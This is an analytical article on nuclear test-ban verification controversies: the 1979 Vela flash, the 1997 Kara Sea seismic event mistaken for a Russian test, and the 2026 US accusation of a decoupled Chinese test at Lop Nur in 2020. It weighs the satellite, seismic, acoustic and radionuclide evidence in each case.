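The Limited Test Ban Treaty had entered into force six days before the launch. The United States had therefore accepted a ban on space tests before it had any detection satellites of this kind in orbit, although the Pentagon had advised against doing so in 1959. The treaty set up no international monitoring system and left each party to rely on its own equipment. Vela gave Washington a way to check the part of the treaty it had been least able to monitor. U.S. Space Force's *Satellite Systems* credits the satellites with successfully monitoring compliance. But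 no secret test in deep space has ever come to light, so the satellites' ability to detect a shielded one has never been demonstrated in practice.

Engineers designed the first satellites to last six months, but even the least successful worked for ten times as long. Between 1967 and 1970, three more pairs followed the original three. These faced the Earth and added optical sensors called bhangmeters, which could detect explosions deep in the atmosphere. According to Sandia Lab News, the new equipment could also detect shielded explosions and explosions behind the Moon.

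Bhangmeters detect the double flash of a nuclear explosion in air. The fireball brightens as it grows, then dims as the shock front at its edge cools. The hot, compressed air in the shock front is opaque and hides the even hotter gas inside. As the front expands and cools, it becomes transparent, and light from the interior escapes as a second peak. Wright and De Geer, in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, write that this second peak lasts about 100 times as long as the first and contains 99 per cent of the energy. Some natural events are as bright and others have similar timing, but they know of none that has both. Analysts can also estimate the explosion's yield from the times of the dip and the second peak.

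### The flash of 22 September 1979

At 00:53 UTC on 22 September 1979, a ten-year-old satellite, Vela 6911, recorded a double flash. The light dipped after about 5 milliseconds and peaked again after 53, which suggested a low-yield explosion. From about 110,000 km up, the satellite's sensors covered an area some 3,000 miles (4,800 km) across, including southern Africa and parts of the South Atlantic, the Indian Ocean and Antarctica. Vela satellites had recorded 41 such flashes before, and other data had confirmed that each came from a nuclear explosion, according to the National Security Archive's *The Vela Incident* (2006).

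Two missile-warning satellites with bhangmeters partly covered the same area but recorded nothing, perhaps because of thick cloud. Aircraft found no radioactive debris, seismic records did not help, and a report of fallout in New Zealand rainwater proved false. A CIA-sponsored panel still found the signal consistent with a nuclear explosion. Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the government, wrote in October that he would bet two to one on a nuclear explosion.

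The White House then appointed eight scientists, including Garwin, under Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer at MIT. Their main objection concerned the satellite's two bhangmeters. One was more sensitive, but the two readings should always have the same relation to each other for a distant source. That relation held during the first pulse but not the second, which suggested a source close to the satellite, where the two sensors had slightly different views.

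In May 1980 the panel concluded that the signal was "probably not from a nuclear explosion". It thought a small meteoroid might have hit the satellite and knocked off particles that reflected sunlight into the sensors. The Vela satellites had recorded about a hundred other unexplained signals, known as the "zoo". Garwin, who had changed his mind, signed the report.

Many government scientists rejected the meteoroid theory. A contractor calculated that two meteoroids passing the satellite would imitate the signal about once in a billion years. The panel's own suggestion, a cloud of debris from a collision, was harder to test because nobody had modelled it in detail. Wright and De Geer later examined it using the satellite's shape, and argue that only a hit on one of the six solar panels next to the sensors, out of 24, could promptly send debris into view. Even then, most of it would fly off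 at right angles to the panel, outside the sensors' view.

They also found that the panel's comparison with earlier explosions was incomplete. Its plots of the two sensors' readings for 12 confirmed tests left out the later part of each signal, where background light distorts the readings. In a recording of a French test in 1974, the two sensors also began to disagree after about 100 milliseconds. A memory fault had erased the second half of Vela 6911's optical recordings from July 1972 to March 1978. Between then and the 1979 flash, the satellite detected only one confirmed explosion, which was too faint to trigger the less sensitive sensor. So nobody had a recent recording that could show whether the ageing sensors still agreed during a real second pulse.

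One of their statistical arguments is much weaker than they suggest. They estimate that a zoo event would match the 1979 signal's brightness and long duration only once in 5,000 events, but they calculate a probability of 0.017 for each event, or about one in 60. Their better argument is that no published zoo event shows both sensors recording two pulses with the timing of a nuclear explosion.

Supporters of the nuclear explanation have not agreed on why the sensors gave different readings in 1979. One contractor blamed a malfunction, but a Sandia scientist, who also thought the signal was nuclear, rejected this because laser calibration had shown the sensors working normally. Wright and De Geer suggest that background light affected one sensor earlier than usual, which is plausible but hard to check now.

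### Sound in the ocean and iodine in sheep

Two other kinds of evidence do not depend on the satellite. The Naval Research Laboratory analysed underwater sound recorded that day and traced it to the area of the Prince Edward Islands, a South African territory in the southern Indian Ocean. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) publishes a State Department memorandum on these findings, in which Jack Varona, a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency, says that the signals were "unique to nuclear shots in a maritime environment". Varona called the Ruina report a "whitewash". The laboratory's report remains secret, so outside scientists cannot check how strong the signals were or what else might have caused them.

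The second kind of evidence is iodine-131, a fission product, which a researcher found in the thyroids of sheep slaughtered in Melbourne in November 1979. In *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, De Geer and Wright (2018) conclude that the sheep could have grazed under a plume from a small test in the southern Indian Ocean. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so no more than about 3 per cent of it would have been left by the start of November. The finding is therefore compatible with a test but cannot prove one.

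A nuclear test explains the published evidence better than a meteoroid does. The meteoroid theory requires debris to follow an unlikely path and produce a signal unlike any of the satellites' other unexplained signals, and it doesn't account for the sound or the iodine. A test still isn't proven, because there is no agreed explanation for why the sensors' readings differed, and the best acoustic evidence is secret. Burr and Cohen, who also favour a test, wrote in 2016 that the debate was still open.

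### A probable test with no proven culprit

Even if the detection had been certain, it would not have shown who was responsible. President Carter wrote in his diary that the cause was "either South Africa, Israel using a ship at sea, or nothing". South Africa was an obvious suspect because it had apparently prepared a test site in the Kalahari two years earlier. An intelligence study in December 1979 implied that South Africa had tested, but nuclear specialists in the intelligence agencies doubted that it had the expertise for such a low-yield device. In February 1980 Carter wrote that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had carried out a test at sea. An Israeli book manuscript, banned by the country's censors, made the same claim. South Africa denied any knowledge of a test, and no public evidence proves that either country was responsible.

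The US government also had reasons not to push for an answer. Both suspects had joined the 1963 treaty, and a finding against Israel could have required sanctions and endangered the peace treaty between Israel and Egypt, then six months old. Burr and Cohen do not show that this pressure changed the Ruina panel's conclusions, but doubt about the signal let the government avoid deciding how to respond, which it did not want to do.

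A ship or aircraft can leave the scene of a test at sea, but the National Academy of Sciences' *CTBT Monitoring Capability* (2002) notes that a state could be confident of escaping blame only if it believed nobody could track its ships and planes or intercept its messages. The Academy considers a test in space easier to attribute, because states try hard to track every object launched there.

### Sensors in orbit today

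The Air Force switched off the last Vela satellite in September 1984. Detectors on the Defense Support Program's missile-warning satellites and on Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites took over its work. SatNews' *Sandia + Los Alamos* (2025) reports that GPS satellites, which orbit about 20,200 km up, carry a system for detecting above-ground nuclear explosions anywhere and at any time. Other American satellites carry a newer set of sensors, the Space and Atmospheric Burst Reporting System.

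All of these belong to the United States. The IMS has no optical or X-ray sensors, on the ground or in space, so its members would depend on national systems to detect a test far above the atmosphere.

Specialists no longer consider space a leading way to cheat. Decoupling and mine masking, the two methods that most concerned the National Research Council in 2012, are both done underground. A state that can launch a shielded device beyond the Moon can probably also dig a cavity for a small test, and testing there doesn't require a rocket launch that other states will notice.

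## The 1997 Kara Sea event

The schemes described so far might lead monitors to miss a test, but monitors who expect cheating can also see a test where there was none. In August 1997 the United States suspected Russia of a secret nuclear explosion at its Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya. The seismic waves that raised the suspicion had come from beneath the Kara Sea, about 130 km from the site, and nearly all seismologists now attribute them to a small earthquake.

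### A busy test site and a small event

Russia had signed the CTBT in September 1996, and nobody had tested a nuclear weapon at Novaya Zemlya since 1990. *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997) reports that American satellites later photographed equipment being lowered into the ground there, with cables leading to nearby buildings. One intelligence analyst called the activity on 14 and 16 August "a dead ringer" for earlier tests. The US Air Force sent a plane to sample the air downwind on 14 August, but the samples showed no trace of a nuclear explosion.

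Russia said it was conducting experiments without nuclear fission. *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty* (van der Vink, Park and colleagues, 1998) points out that preparations for a subcritical experiment, which the treaty permits, are nearly identical to those for a nuclear test. Satellite photographs therefore could not show which of the two Russia was preparing.

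At 02:11 UTC on 16 August, seismometers in northern Europe and Russia recorded a small event. The prototype of the CTBTO's data centre, then in Virginia, averaged readings from two stations and put the magnitude at 3.9. Sykes (1997) explains in *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating* that this was too high because a weak event registers mainly at stations that record unusually strong waves. After correcting for this, Sykes obtained 3.25. NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological centre, estimated 3.5.

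These differences change the estimated size of the suspected test. For small coupled explosions at Novaya Zemlya, the National Research Council uses mb = 4.3 + log₁₀ Y. A magnitude of 3.9 would mean about 400 tons, 3.5 about 160 tons and 3.25 about 90 tons. Sykes's own conversion gives only about 50 tons, while the Washington Times reported 100 to 1,000 tons.

### How the first location went wrong

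About an hour after the event, the prototype centre's computers located it at sea, and the centre's analysts confirmed this within days. They did this without data from the most important array for the region, ARCESS in northern Norway, which was under repair.

American intelligence had the same data, but on 18 August the Nuclear Test Intelligence Committee, a group of about ten specialists chaired by the CIA, discarded the signals from Russia and Sweden because it considered those stations poorly calibrated. The remaining data suggested that the event was probably at sea but could have been at the test site. The alert to policymakers left out this doubt. It placed the event at the test site and gave the coordinates of an earlier nuclear test, an error that intelligence officials told Smith they could not explain.

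Van der Vink and colleagues show why relying on so few stations was misleading. The time between the arrivals of the P and S waves at a station shows how far away an event was, but not in which direction. By coincidence, the FINES array in southern Finland was almost exactly as far from the event as from the test site, so the time gap matched the one it had recorded from the last Soviet test in October 1990. Stations in southern Norway were in a similar direction from the area, so their data could not settle where the event had occurred.

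Richards and Kim (1997), in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, found that the gap between the P and S wave arrivals at Kevo, a station in northern Finland, was about eight seconds longer than for the 1990 test. At that range each extra second corresponds to about 10 km, so the source was some 80 km further from Kevo than the test site was. Hartse (1997), in *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event*, added data from a station on Spitsbergen and placed the event under the Kara Sea, more than 100 km southeast of the test site.

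The committee's concern about calibration had some basis, because standard tables of wave speeds fit northern Europe poorly. But when Schweitzer and Kennett (2002) used regional tables instead in *Comparison of location procedures*, the estimated location moved by only about 20 km. An error of that size could not have put the estimate at sea if the event had happened on land at the test site.

### From a classified alert to the newspapers

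On 20 August the State Department summoned the Russian ambassador to complain, and the senior American diplomat in Moscow also delivered a complaint. The next day Frode Ringdal, the head of NORSAR, faxed the Pentagon that the event was at least 100 km from the test site. According to Sykes, the fax had been in the Pentagon's treaty office for a week when the Washington Times reported on 28 August that officials suspected a Russian test. The Pentagon then spoke publicly of an event "with explosive characteristics" near the test range. A spokesman for Russia's atomic ministry told Bellona (1997), an environmental organisation, that the event was natural activity at the bottom of the Kara Sea.

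The newspaper also reported two supposed signs of an explosion, which Sykes rejects. One was that the waves began sharply, but an earthquake's waves can do that too at some stations. The other was a depth of zero, but analysts had set the depth to zero because no station was close enough to determine it.

In early September the intelligence committee accepted that the event was at sea and unrelated to the activity on land. This correction did not fully reach the White House. In mid-October Robert Bell, of the National Security Council, told Smith that the event was "more likely than not explosive in nature". The Arms Control Association's *The Issues Behind the CTB Treaty Ratification Debate* reproduces a press conference on 20 October at which Bell called the data an enigma and denied that the government had ever accused Russia. He said it had approached Moscow quickly because the seismic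 data were already on the internet and a leak seemed likely.

### Whether the waves came from an earthquake

Richards and Kim thought the location alone ruled out a nuclear test. The sea there is about 400 metres deep, so a tester would have had to either carry out a vast drilling operation or set off an explosion that underwater microphones could detect. The CIA searched its sources and found no sign of drilling, underwater blast sounds or unusual radioactivity. This is strong evidence against a nuclear test, but it does not rule out every other explosion or accident. Some officials wondered whether the hull of a submarine Russia had dumped in the Kara Sea had suddenly collapsed.

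Seismologists tried to identify the source from its P/S ratio, the amplitude of its P waves divided by that of its S waves, which is usually lower for earthquakes than for explosions. *P/S ratios for seismic events near Novaya Zemlya* (Ringdal, 1997) and *Observed Characteristics of Regional Seismic Phases and Implications for P/S Discrimination* (Ringdal and Kremenetskaya, 1999) found that whether the ratio indicated an earthquake or an explosion depended on the station and the frequency.

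| Station and distance from the event | Frequency | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kevo, 1,130 km | 3–5 Hz | Ratio much lower than for the 1990 nuclear test | That test was two magnitude units larger |
| FINES, 1,800 km | 1.5–3 Hz | Ratio near 1, against well above 1 for the 1990 test | S waves barely above the noise |
| NORSAR array, about 2,200 km | 1.5–3 Hz | Inconclusive | No clear S waves |
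| Amderma, Russia, about 300 km | 3–8 Hz | Ratio between those of two mine blasts | No confirmed earthquake for comparison |

The Kevo result looks like good evidence of an earthquake, and Hartse reached the same conclusion from frequencies above 4 Hz. Ringdal objected that the ratio might depend on an explosion's size as well as the type of source. In NORSAR's recordings of past Soviet tests, larger explosions had higher ratios. The ratios of small and large tests differed by about as much as those of the 1997 event and the 1990 test recorded at Kevo. A small explosion might therefore have looked like an earthquake in the Kevo comparison.

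However, Ringdal could show this effect only at 1 to 3 Hz, because NORSAR is too far from Novaya Zemlya to record higher frequencies from there. The National Research Council later compared the event with five nuclear tests at 6 to 8 Hz, correcting for distance, and found that it was clearly different from them. High-frequency ratios also identified North Korea's small 2006 test as an explosion. These results weaken Ringdal's objection, but they don't replace a Kevo recording of a small explosion near Novaya Zemlya, which nobody had.

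### The second event, the timing and the depth

Ringdal, Kværna and colleagues searched the Spitsbergen recordings by eye and found a second event, of magnitude 2.6, from the same area a little more than four hours after the first (*The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997*, 1997). The prototype centre had not listed it because it was too weak to meet the centre's criteria. Richards and Kim interpreted it as an aftershock, and argued that small nuclear explosions at Novaya Zemlya would not produce detectable aftershocks.

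The Norwegian and Russian team was more cautious. It would have preferred to see several aftershocks, but found no others in the following two weeks. Sykes reports that some people revived old evasion scenarios, in which Russia had either buried two devices under the seabed and fired them four hours apart or tested on land just after the earthquake. No evidence supported either scenario, and the first would have required drilling, of which the CIA had found none.

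The main hint of human activity was the timing. Ringdal and Kremenetskaya calculated that the first event began almost exactly on the minute, as a scheduled blast might, with an uncertainty of less than a second. This is weak evidence, because about one natural event in 30 would begin within a second of a full minute by chance. The calculation also assumed that the source was at the surface, and the second event did not begin on the minute.

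That assumption was probably wrong. Schweitzer and Kennett reread the recordings from 23 stations and used different wave speeds for different paths. They concluded that the source was at least 10 km deep and most likely about 20 km. A depth of 20 km would change the calculated starting time by roughly two seconds and remove the coincidence. It would also rule out a nuclear test, because the deepest one on record was at about 4 km, according to Sykes.

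Schweitzer and Kennett needed both the P and the S readings from Amderma, the closest station, to determine the depth. But there was a precedent nearby for an earthquake that deep. *The seismic disturbance on 1986 August 1 near Novaya Zemlya* (Marshall, Stewart and Lilwall, 1989) had shown that the 1986 event was an earthquake at 24 km. Schweitzer and Kennett also found no sign of the repeated pulses that an underwater explosion produces as its gas bubble expands and collapses.

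In 1999, Ringdal and Kremenetskaya still described the source as unresolved. They did not dispute the location, but they saw no evidence in the seismic waves strong enough to identify an explosion with confidence. The later depth estimate and the high-frequency comparison make an earthquake by far the best explanation.

### What the CIA's panel concluded

George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, asked four outside experts to review the case. They were Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of the CIA; the physicist Sidney Drell; Roger Hagengruber of Sandia National Laboratories; and Eugene Herrin, who had chaired the military's main seismological advisory panel for 15 years. The CIA's *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site* (1997), released on 4 November, summarised their findings:

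- Russia had conducted experiments related to nuclear weapons at Novaya Zemlya in mid-August.
- The seismic event was not nuclear and almost certainly had nothing to do with those experiments.
- The seismic data could not show with certainty whether it was an earthquake or an explosion.

The last finding was surprising because Herrin had told Smith two weeks earlier, "It's an earthquake." The Arms Control Association's editorial *Testing the CTB Regime* called the panel's caution inexplicable and said it made the monitoring system look worse than it was.

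The panel thought the case showed how hard it is to assess tests with very low yields, while its critics Richards and Kim thought it showed that monitors could watch Novaya Zemlya down to magnitude 3 or lower. Both have a point, since the network located a very small event within an hour but seismologists needed years to settle what had caused it. The earthquake at sea also could not show whether the experiments on land had released any nuclear energy. Sykes later noted that stations had detected no seismic waves from the test site on the days of the reported experiments, so any yield must have been tiny.

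### Repeated false alarms and what they cost

The 1997 alarm was one of several at Novaya Zemlya. The table gives four others, mainly from Sykes's accounts.

| Date | Magnitude | Reason for suspicion | Later finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1986 | 4.3 | A Pentagon research official could not identify it | Earthquake 24 km deep |
| December 1992 | 2.7 | The test site lay within the margin of error | P/S ratio unlike that of past tests |
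| January 1996 | 2.4 | Activity at the test site; press reports of a test | More than 200 km from the site |
| September 1999 | No event detected on one of the two dates | Activity at the test site | Any coupled test on that date was below about one ton |

Monitors should expect such coincidences. Sykes counted five small earthquakes near Novaya Zemlya in 11 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one earthquake nearby during a busy three months at the test site is about 11 per cent. The chance rises as better instruments detect smaller earthquakes. In Nevada, where earthquakes are much more common, van der Vink and colleagues report that stations recorded four at the test site on the day of the second American subcritical experiment in 1997.

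The satellite photographs gave analysts good reason to look closely at any seismic event. But they could support a claim of a test only if the event had happened at the test site, and the seismic data indicated that it had happened elsewhere. Harold Smith, a senior Pentagon official, thought the activity at the site had left the intelligence community "spring-loaded" to conclude that Russia had tested.

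The mistake came at a bad time for the treaty. President Clinton sent it to the Senate on 22 September, while officials were still calling the event ambiguous, and opponents cited the case as evidence that nobody could verify a ban. Russia demanded an apology, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. A senior Russian scientist later told Sykes that such an accusation at the height of the Cold War would have seriously raised tensions. The Arms Control Association also worried that other governments might not believe American intelligence when it found a real test.

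Outside scientists helped limit the damage. Jeffrey Park's *Fallout From a Nuclear Nonevent* describes how university seismologists obtained recordings from open stations and faxed them to one another. The Kevo station, whose data did most to correct the location, was not part of the IMS. Ringdal's team had also used Kevo's data, but lost time because nobody had set up a way to retrieve such data quickly. The Pentagon withdrew permission for the prototype centre's director to present the centre's analysis at a research meeting in September. The National Research Council later advised monitors to use all available data, include stations in different directions, and make sure corrections reach policymakers.

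### What an inspection could have settled

A White House official told Smith that the case strengthened the argument for the CTBT, which provides for consultations and on-site inspections. But an inspection would have been less useful than this suggests. It could cover only 1,000 square kilometres, and a circle of that area centred on the event, with a radius of about 18 km, would not have come close to the test site. Inspectors at sea could have looked for radioactivity and signs of drilling. Finding neither would have strengthened the case against a nuclear test, but would not have proved that the event was an earthquake.

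A state that wanted to inspect the test site instead would have had to argue, against the best seismic evidence, that the event might have happened there. Inspectors might then have found radioactive gas, or found none, which might have supported Russia's account of the experiments. Russia could also have invited observers. But the United States had rejected a similar proposal for its own experiments in Nevada that year, and a senior Pentagon official had called the proposal unnecessary and "not prudent".

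Sykes proposed several cheaper precautions. The nuclear powers could install seismic stations at or near their test sites and share the data almost immediately. They could also set off announced chemical explosions of 20 to 50 tons with foreign observers present, so that monitors would know what a small explosion there looks like. Ringdal's team wanted a similar calibration explosion in the Kara Sea. Data from such stations would have promptly settled where the 1997 event occurred, and recordings of small explosions would have answered Ringdal's main objection to the P/S comparison.

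## The June 2020 event near Lop Nur

In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and muffling it in an underground cavity. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first time Washington had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a CTBT signatory. It was apparently also the first time the United States had publicly accused a named country of using decoupling to hide a test. Seismologists eventually established where the Kara Sea event had happened by using recordings from several directions, but those outside government have had only one good station for the 2020 event.

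### The accusation and the replies

Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, made the accusation in Geneva on 6 February, the day after the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired. His speech, reproduced in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), gave a date and a method but no data. He added that China had been "preparing for tests with designated yields in the hundreds of tons", but did not say the 2020 test had been that large.

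Eleven days later, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave more detail at a Washington think tank, according to the Hudson Institute's transcript, *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New START Treaty* (2026). He said an IMS station at Makanchi, Kazakhstan, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at 09:18 UTC. Al Arabiya English's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) puts the station 720 km from the test site. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that the event was anything but a single explosion, and ruled out an earthquake and a ripple-fired mine blast. A Japanese reporter asked whether the conclusion rested more on circumstantial evidence than on intelligence. Yeaw repeated the time and magnitude and urged other seismologists to look at the data.

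China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others, and DiNanno cited that announcement just before accusing China.

The CTBTO (2026) first replied on 6 February, stating that its network had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" at the time of the alleged test, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding. On 17 February it said that it had detected two very small events at 09:18, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500 tons at which it can identify a test, so it could not determine their cause from these data alone. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the first statement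 left the events out. The two statements are compatible, since the first responded to reports of a test of hundreds of tons, but together they made the CTBTO appear to have changed its position.

### Where the waves came from

Yeaw placed the event right by the test site, but Osugi points out that the CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are well over 100 km away from it. NORSAR, the Norwegian centre that had helped to resolve the Kara Sea case, also found the signal but cautioned that nobody could locate its source precisely.

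With only one array, the location depends heavily on the estimated direction of the waves. At 720 km, a 5-degree error in direction moves the estimate sideways by about 63 km, and a 10-degree error moves it by about 127 km. The CTBTO's two positions are about 59 km apart.

An earthquake occurred elsewhere in Xinjiang 80 minutes after the event at 09:18. Although it was more than ten times as strong, two estimates of its location differ by about 44 km, which shows how uncertain locations in this region can be. EMSC (2020), a European earthquake catalogue, lists a depth of 10 km and a magnitude of 4.2, based on 17 stations. The CTBTO's own bulletin, which Kitov quotes, lists a depth of zero and a magnitude of 3.87, based on 19 P-wave readings.

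The 12-second gap has also been used to argue that the event was an explosion. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) explains that two closely spaced jolts can come from an underground explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity, or simply from earthquakes. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, favours the collapse explanation and places the event beneath the test site. But a cavity collapses where the explosion took place, and the CTBTO's positions for the two events are tens of kilometres apart, so the second event was not a collapse if those positions are roughly right. The positions may be too uncertain to rule out a collapse, but in that case Makanchi's recording cannot be used to place the event beneath the test site either.

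A collapse would also fit poorly with effective decoupling, because a cavity that collapsed after 12 seconds was probably unstable or too small for the explosion. Yeaw spoke of a single explosion and did not mention a second event.

### Whether it was an explosion

The best public evidence for an explosion is NORSAR's finding that the P waves were strong compared with the S waves. Ben Dando, who heads NORSAR's verification work, said this was consistent with an explosion (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). But the signal was weak and came from a single station, so Dando thought a natural event was still possible. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

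This caution is justified, since the Kara Sea case showed how much the P/S ratio can vary between stations. Comparing a new event with known earthquakes and explosions from the same place is more reliable. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk did this in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (2022) for a magnitude 4.8 event near the test site and found that it resembled earlier earthquakes more than past nuclear tests. The 2022 event's waves were about 110 times as strong as those of the 2020 event, so several stations in Central Asia recorded it well.

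Yeaw also said it was "pretty obvious from the seismic graphs" that the test had involved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Seismic data cannot establish that, as the 1993 chemical explosion in Nevada showed.

Other analysts searched for the event with different data, and none found clear support for the accusation. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, found no sign of an explosion near the test site in public seismic data, according to NPR (2026). Yeaw had not yet published the time of the event, so Lewis had to search a whole day of recordings for a very weak signal.

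Kitov also had only the date, so he reprocessed IMS recordings from 21 to 23 June 2020. He used waveform correlation, with 76 earlier events as templates, and searched an area of roughly 750 by 780 km. The search produced 30 candidate events, which no analyst had reviewed. Twelve were on 22 June, a day for which the CTBTO's bulletin lists only the later earthquake. Most of the 30 were in places with a history of earthquakes or industrial blasting, and 20 fell between 06:00 and 15:00, which Kitov takes as a sign of mining. However, he does not give the time zone. If the hours are in UTC, they run from about noon to 9 pm in local solar time at Lop Nur, which would be unusual working hours for a mine.

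Kitov's search is a poor test of the American claim. He does not report whether any candidate began at 09:18. His templates apparently date from 2003 or later, so they include none of China's nuclear tests, which ended in 1996. He chose them around grid points 1.5 degrees (up to about 165 km) apart, but he notes that a template at a regional station matches only events within several kilometres. An explosion in a test tunnel could easily have been too far from any template to match. A search with templates from old Lop Nur tests would be more informative. Liang cites a 2020 report in which Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin, of a centre at the Livermore laboratory, estimate that such templates might let the IMS detect new explosions of a few tons or less.

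The search does show that small events are common in the region. Ten candidates a day is probably an overestimate, since some may be false, but a weak signal from somewhere around Lop Nur on a given day would not be unusual. Yeaw did not say how American analysts found this one, which affects how strong the evidence is. If intelligence had already pointed to a test at about 09:18 on 22 June, a matching signal would be strong corroboration. If they had searched years of recordings for anything that looked like an explosion, they would probably have found a few such signals by chance.

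### What satellite images showed

In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington compared commercial images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March 2020 and 25 June 2020, three days after the alleged test. They saw no significant change, including at Tunnel 5, which has since been busy. They called the result inconclusive because China could have tested elsewhere on the large site, or in the same tunnel without leaving visible traces.

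The dates also limit what the comparison could show. By Leith's figures for hard rock, fully decoupling a 400-ton explosion would require a spherical cavity about 29 metres across, and digging it would bring up about 36,000 tonnes of granite. Workers would probably have finished digging before late March, so images from before the excavation began would be more useful. A small, well-contained explosion would not necessarily leave a crater.

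The US government had noticed digging at the site earlier. TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* quotes a State Department report from June 2020 that listed "extensive excavation activities" at Lop Nur and the use of explosive containment chambers. Later images show new tunnels and drilling rigs. As at Novaya Zemlya in 1997, this work could support either a nuclear test or the subcritical experiments that the treaty allows. SWP notes similar construction at the American and Russian test sites.

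### What magnitude 2.75 could mean

For a coupled explosion in rock that transmits waves well, as at Lop Nur, the National Research Council's formula with a slope of 1.0 gives

log₁₀ Y = 2.75 − 4.45 = −1.70

so Y is about 0.020 kt, or 20 tons. With a slope of 0.75, which the council reserves for larger tests, the answer would be about 5 tons. The upper-limit formula by Khalturin and colleagues gives 2.6 tons. NORSAR's estimate of 3 to 15 tons, which Osugi reports, covers most of this range, and SWP attributes an estimate of 10 tons to the State Department.

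If the explosion took place in a cavity, its true yield was the coupled yield multiplied by the decoupling factor.

| Source of the coupled yield | Coupled | Hard rock, factor 20 | Hard rock, factor 40 | Salt, factor 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORSAR, low end | 3 tons | 60 tons | 120 tons | 210 tons |
| State Department, according to SWP | 10 tons | 200 tons | 400 tons | 700 tons |
| NORSAR, high end | 15 tons | 300 tons | 600 tons | 1,050 tons |
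| National Research Council's formula | 20 tons | 400 tons | 800 tons | 1,400 tons |

The salt column probably does not apply, because a decoupling cavity would need a thick salt deposit hundreds of metres down, and the National Research Council found none at the test site. Liang adds that China's past tests there were in granite or other rock. Rodgers and Bermudez call the geology suited to decoupling because Lop Nur is a salt lake, but salt on a lake bed is of no use for this purpose. A cavity elsewhere in the region might be in salt, but Yeaw's claim concerns the test site.

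The table's yields for hard rock therefore range from 60 to 800 tons, and the real uncertainty is larger. An error of 0.25 in the magnitude would change every yield by a factor of about 1.8. An error of about 0.65, as large as the one Sykes found in the first Kara Sea magnitude, would reduce the formula's 20 tons to about 4.5. No nuclear test has measured the decoupling factor in granite, so it could also be well below 20. The Nevada experiment of September 2026, which Singh linked to the Chinese case, was in a different rock. Yeaw had better grounds for saying that the yield was "impossible to tell".

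SWP argues that the 200 to 400 tons in the table's second row is too much for the chemical explosives in permitted weapons experiments, and so strongly suggests a nuclear explosion. This reasoning is circular, because the figure is that high only if one assumes a cavity. Without a cavity, a few tons of ordinary explosive would be enough to produce the signal. Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst, made this point to Science and added that nothing published about the signal was unique to an explosion, a nuclear device or the test site.

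Makanchi's recording could hardly have revealed a cavity. Scaling the National Research Council's corner frequencies by the cube root of the yield gives about 16 Hz for a coupled explosion of 20 tons and 37 Hz for a decoupled one of 400 tons. The two would look much the same below 16 Hz. Regional stations in this part of Asia often record up to 20 Hz, which leaves a narrow band, from about 16 to 20 Hz, for telling them apart in a weak signal from 720 km away. The United States must therefore either have other evidence of decoupling or be assuming that a test this faint was muffled.

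### The evidence that could settle it

An earthquake, a chemical blast and a decoupled nuclear test would differ in several ways that investigators could check.

| Evidence | What it would help to distinguish | Why outsiders lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings from stations near Lop Nur | An earthquake from an explosion, by location, depth and first movement of the ground | China keeps most of its seismic data closed |
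| Radioactive xenon or argon-37 | A nuclear explosion from a chemical one | Nobody has announced a detection |
| Surveys of the ground for a cavity | A decoupled explosion from an earthquake or a coupled blast | Inspectors have no right to enter |
| Intercepted messages or images of the device's installation | A nuclear test from a permitted experiment | The United States has not said whether it has any |

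Nearby seismic recordings would be the easiest evidence for China to supply. The China Earthquake Administration runs a large network of seismometers, and Paul Richards told Science that Chinese seismologists surely had relevant data. The data would help clear China if they pointed to an earthquake, but they could also expose a test. In its June 2020 report, the State Department complained that China had also frequently blocked the data from its IMS stations.

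It is too late to look for gas from a 2020 test. By February 2026, about 59 half-lives of argon-37 had passed, leaving none to detect. American aircraft may have collected air samples at the time, but the US government has not said that they did. The lack of any announced detection is only weak evidence against a test. Kitov expects gas from a test in hard rock to escape through cracks and be easy to detect, but North Korea's 2009 test left no detectable xenon, which shows that he is too confident.

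A cavity would last longer, and according to Science, inspectors could look for one by measuring gravity and electrical resistance at the surface or by sending artificial seismic waves through the ground. Osugi notes that if the treaty were in force, the United States could request an inspection after seeking clarification from China. It would first have to decide where to look, because a circular inspection area could be at most about 36 km across. That is too small to cover both of the CTBTO's positions, and the test site is even further away. Osugi also suggests that advance notice of chemical explosions might have prevented the suspicion, but the voluntary notification scheme only covers explosions of 300 tons or more, and a much smaller coupled chemical blast could have made this signal.

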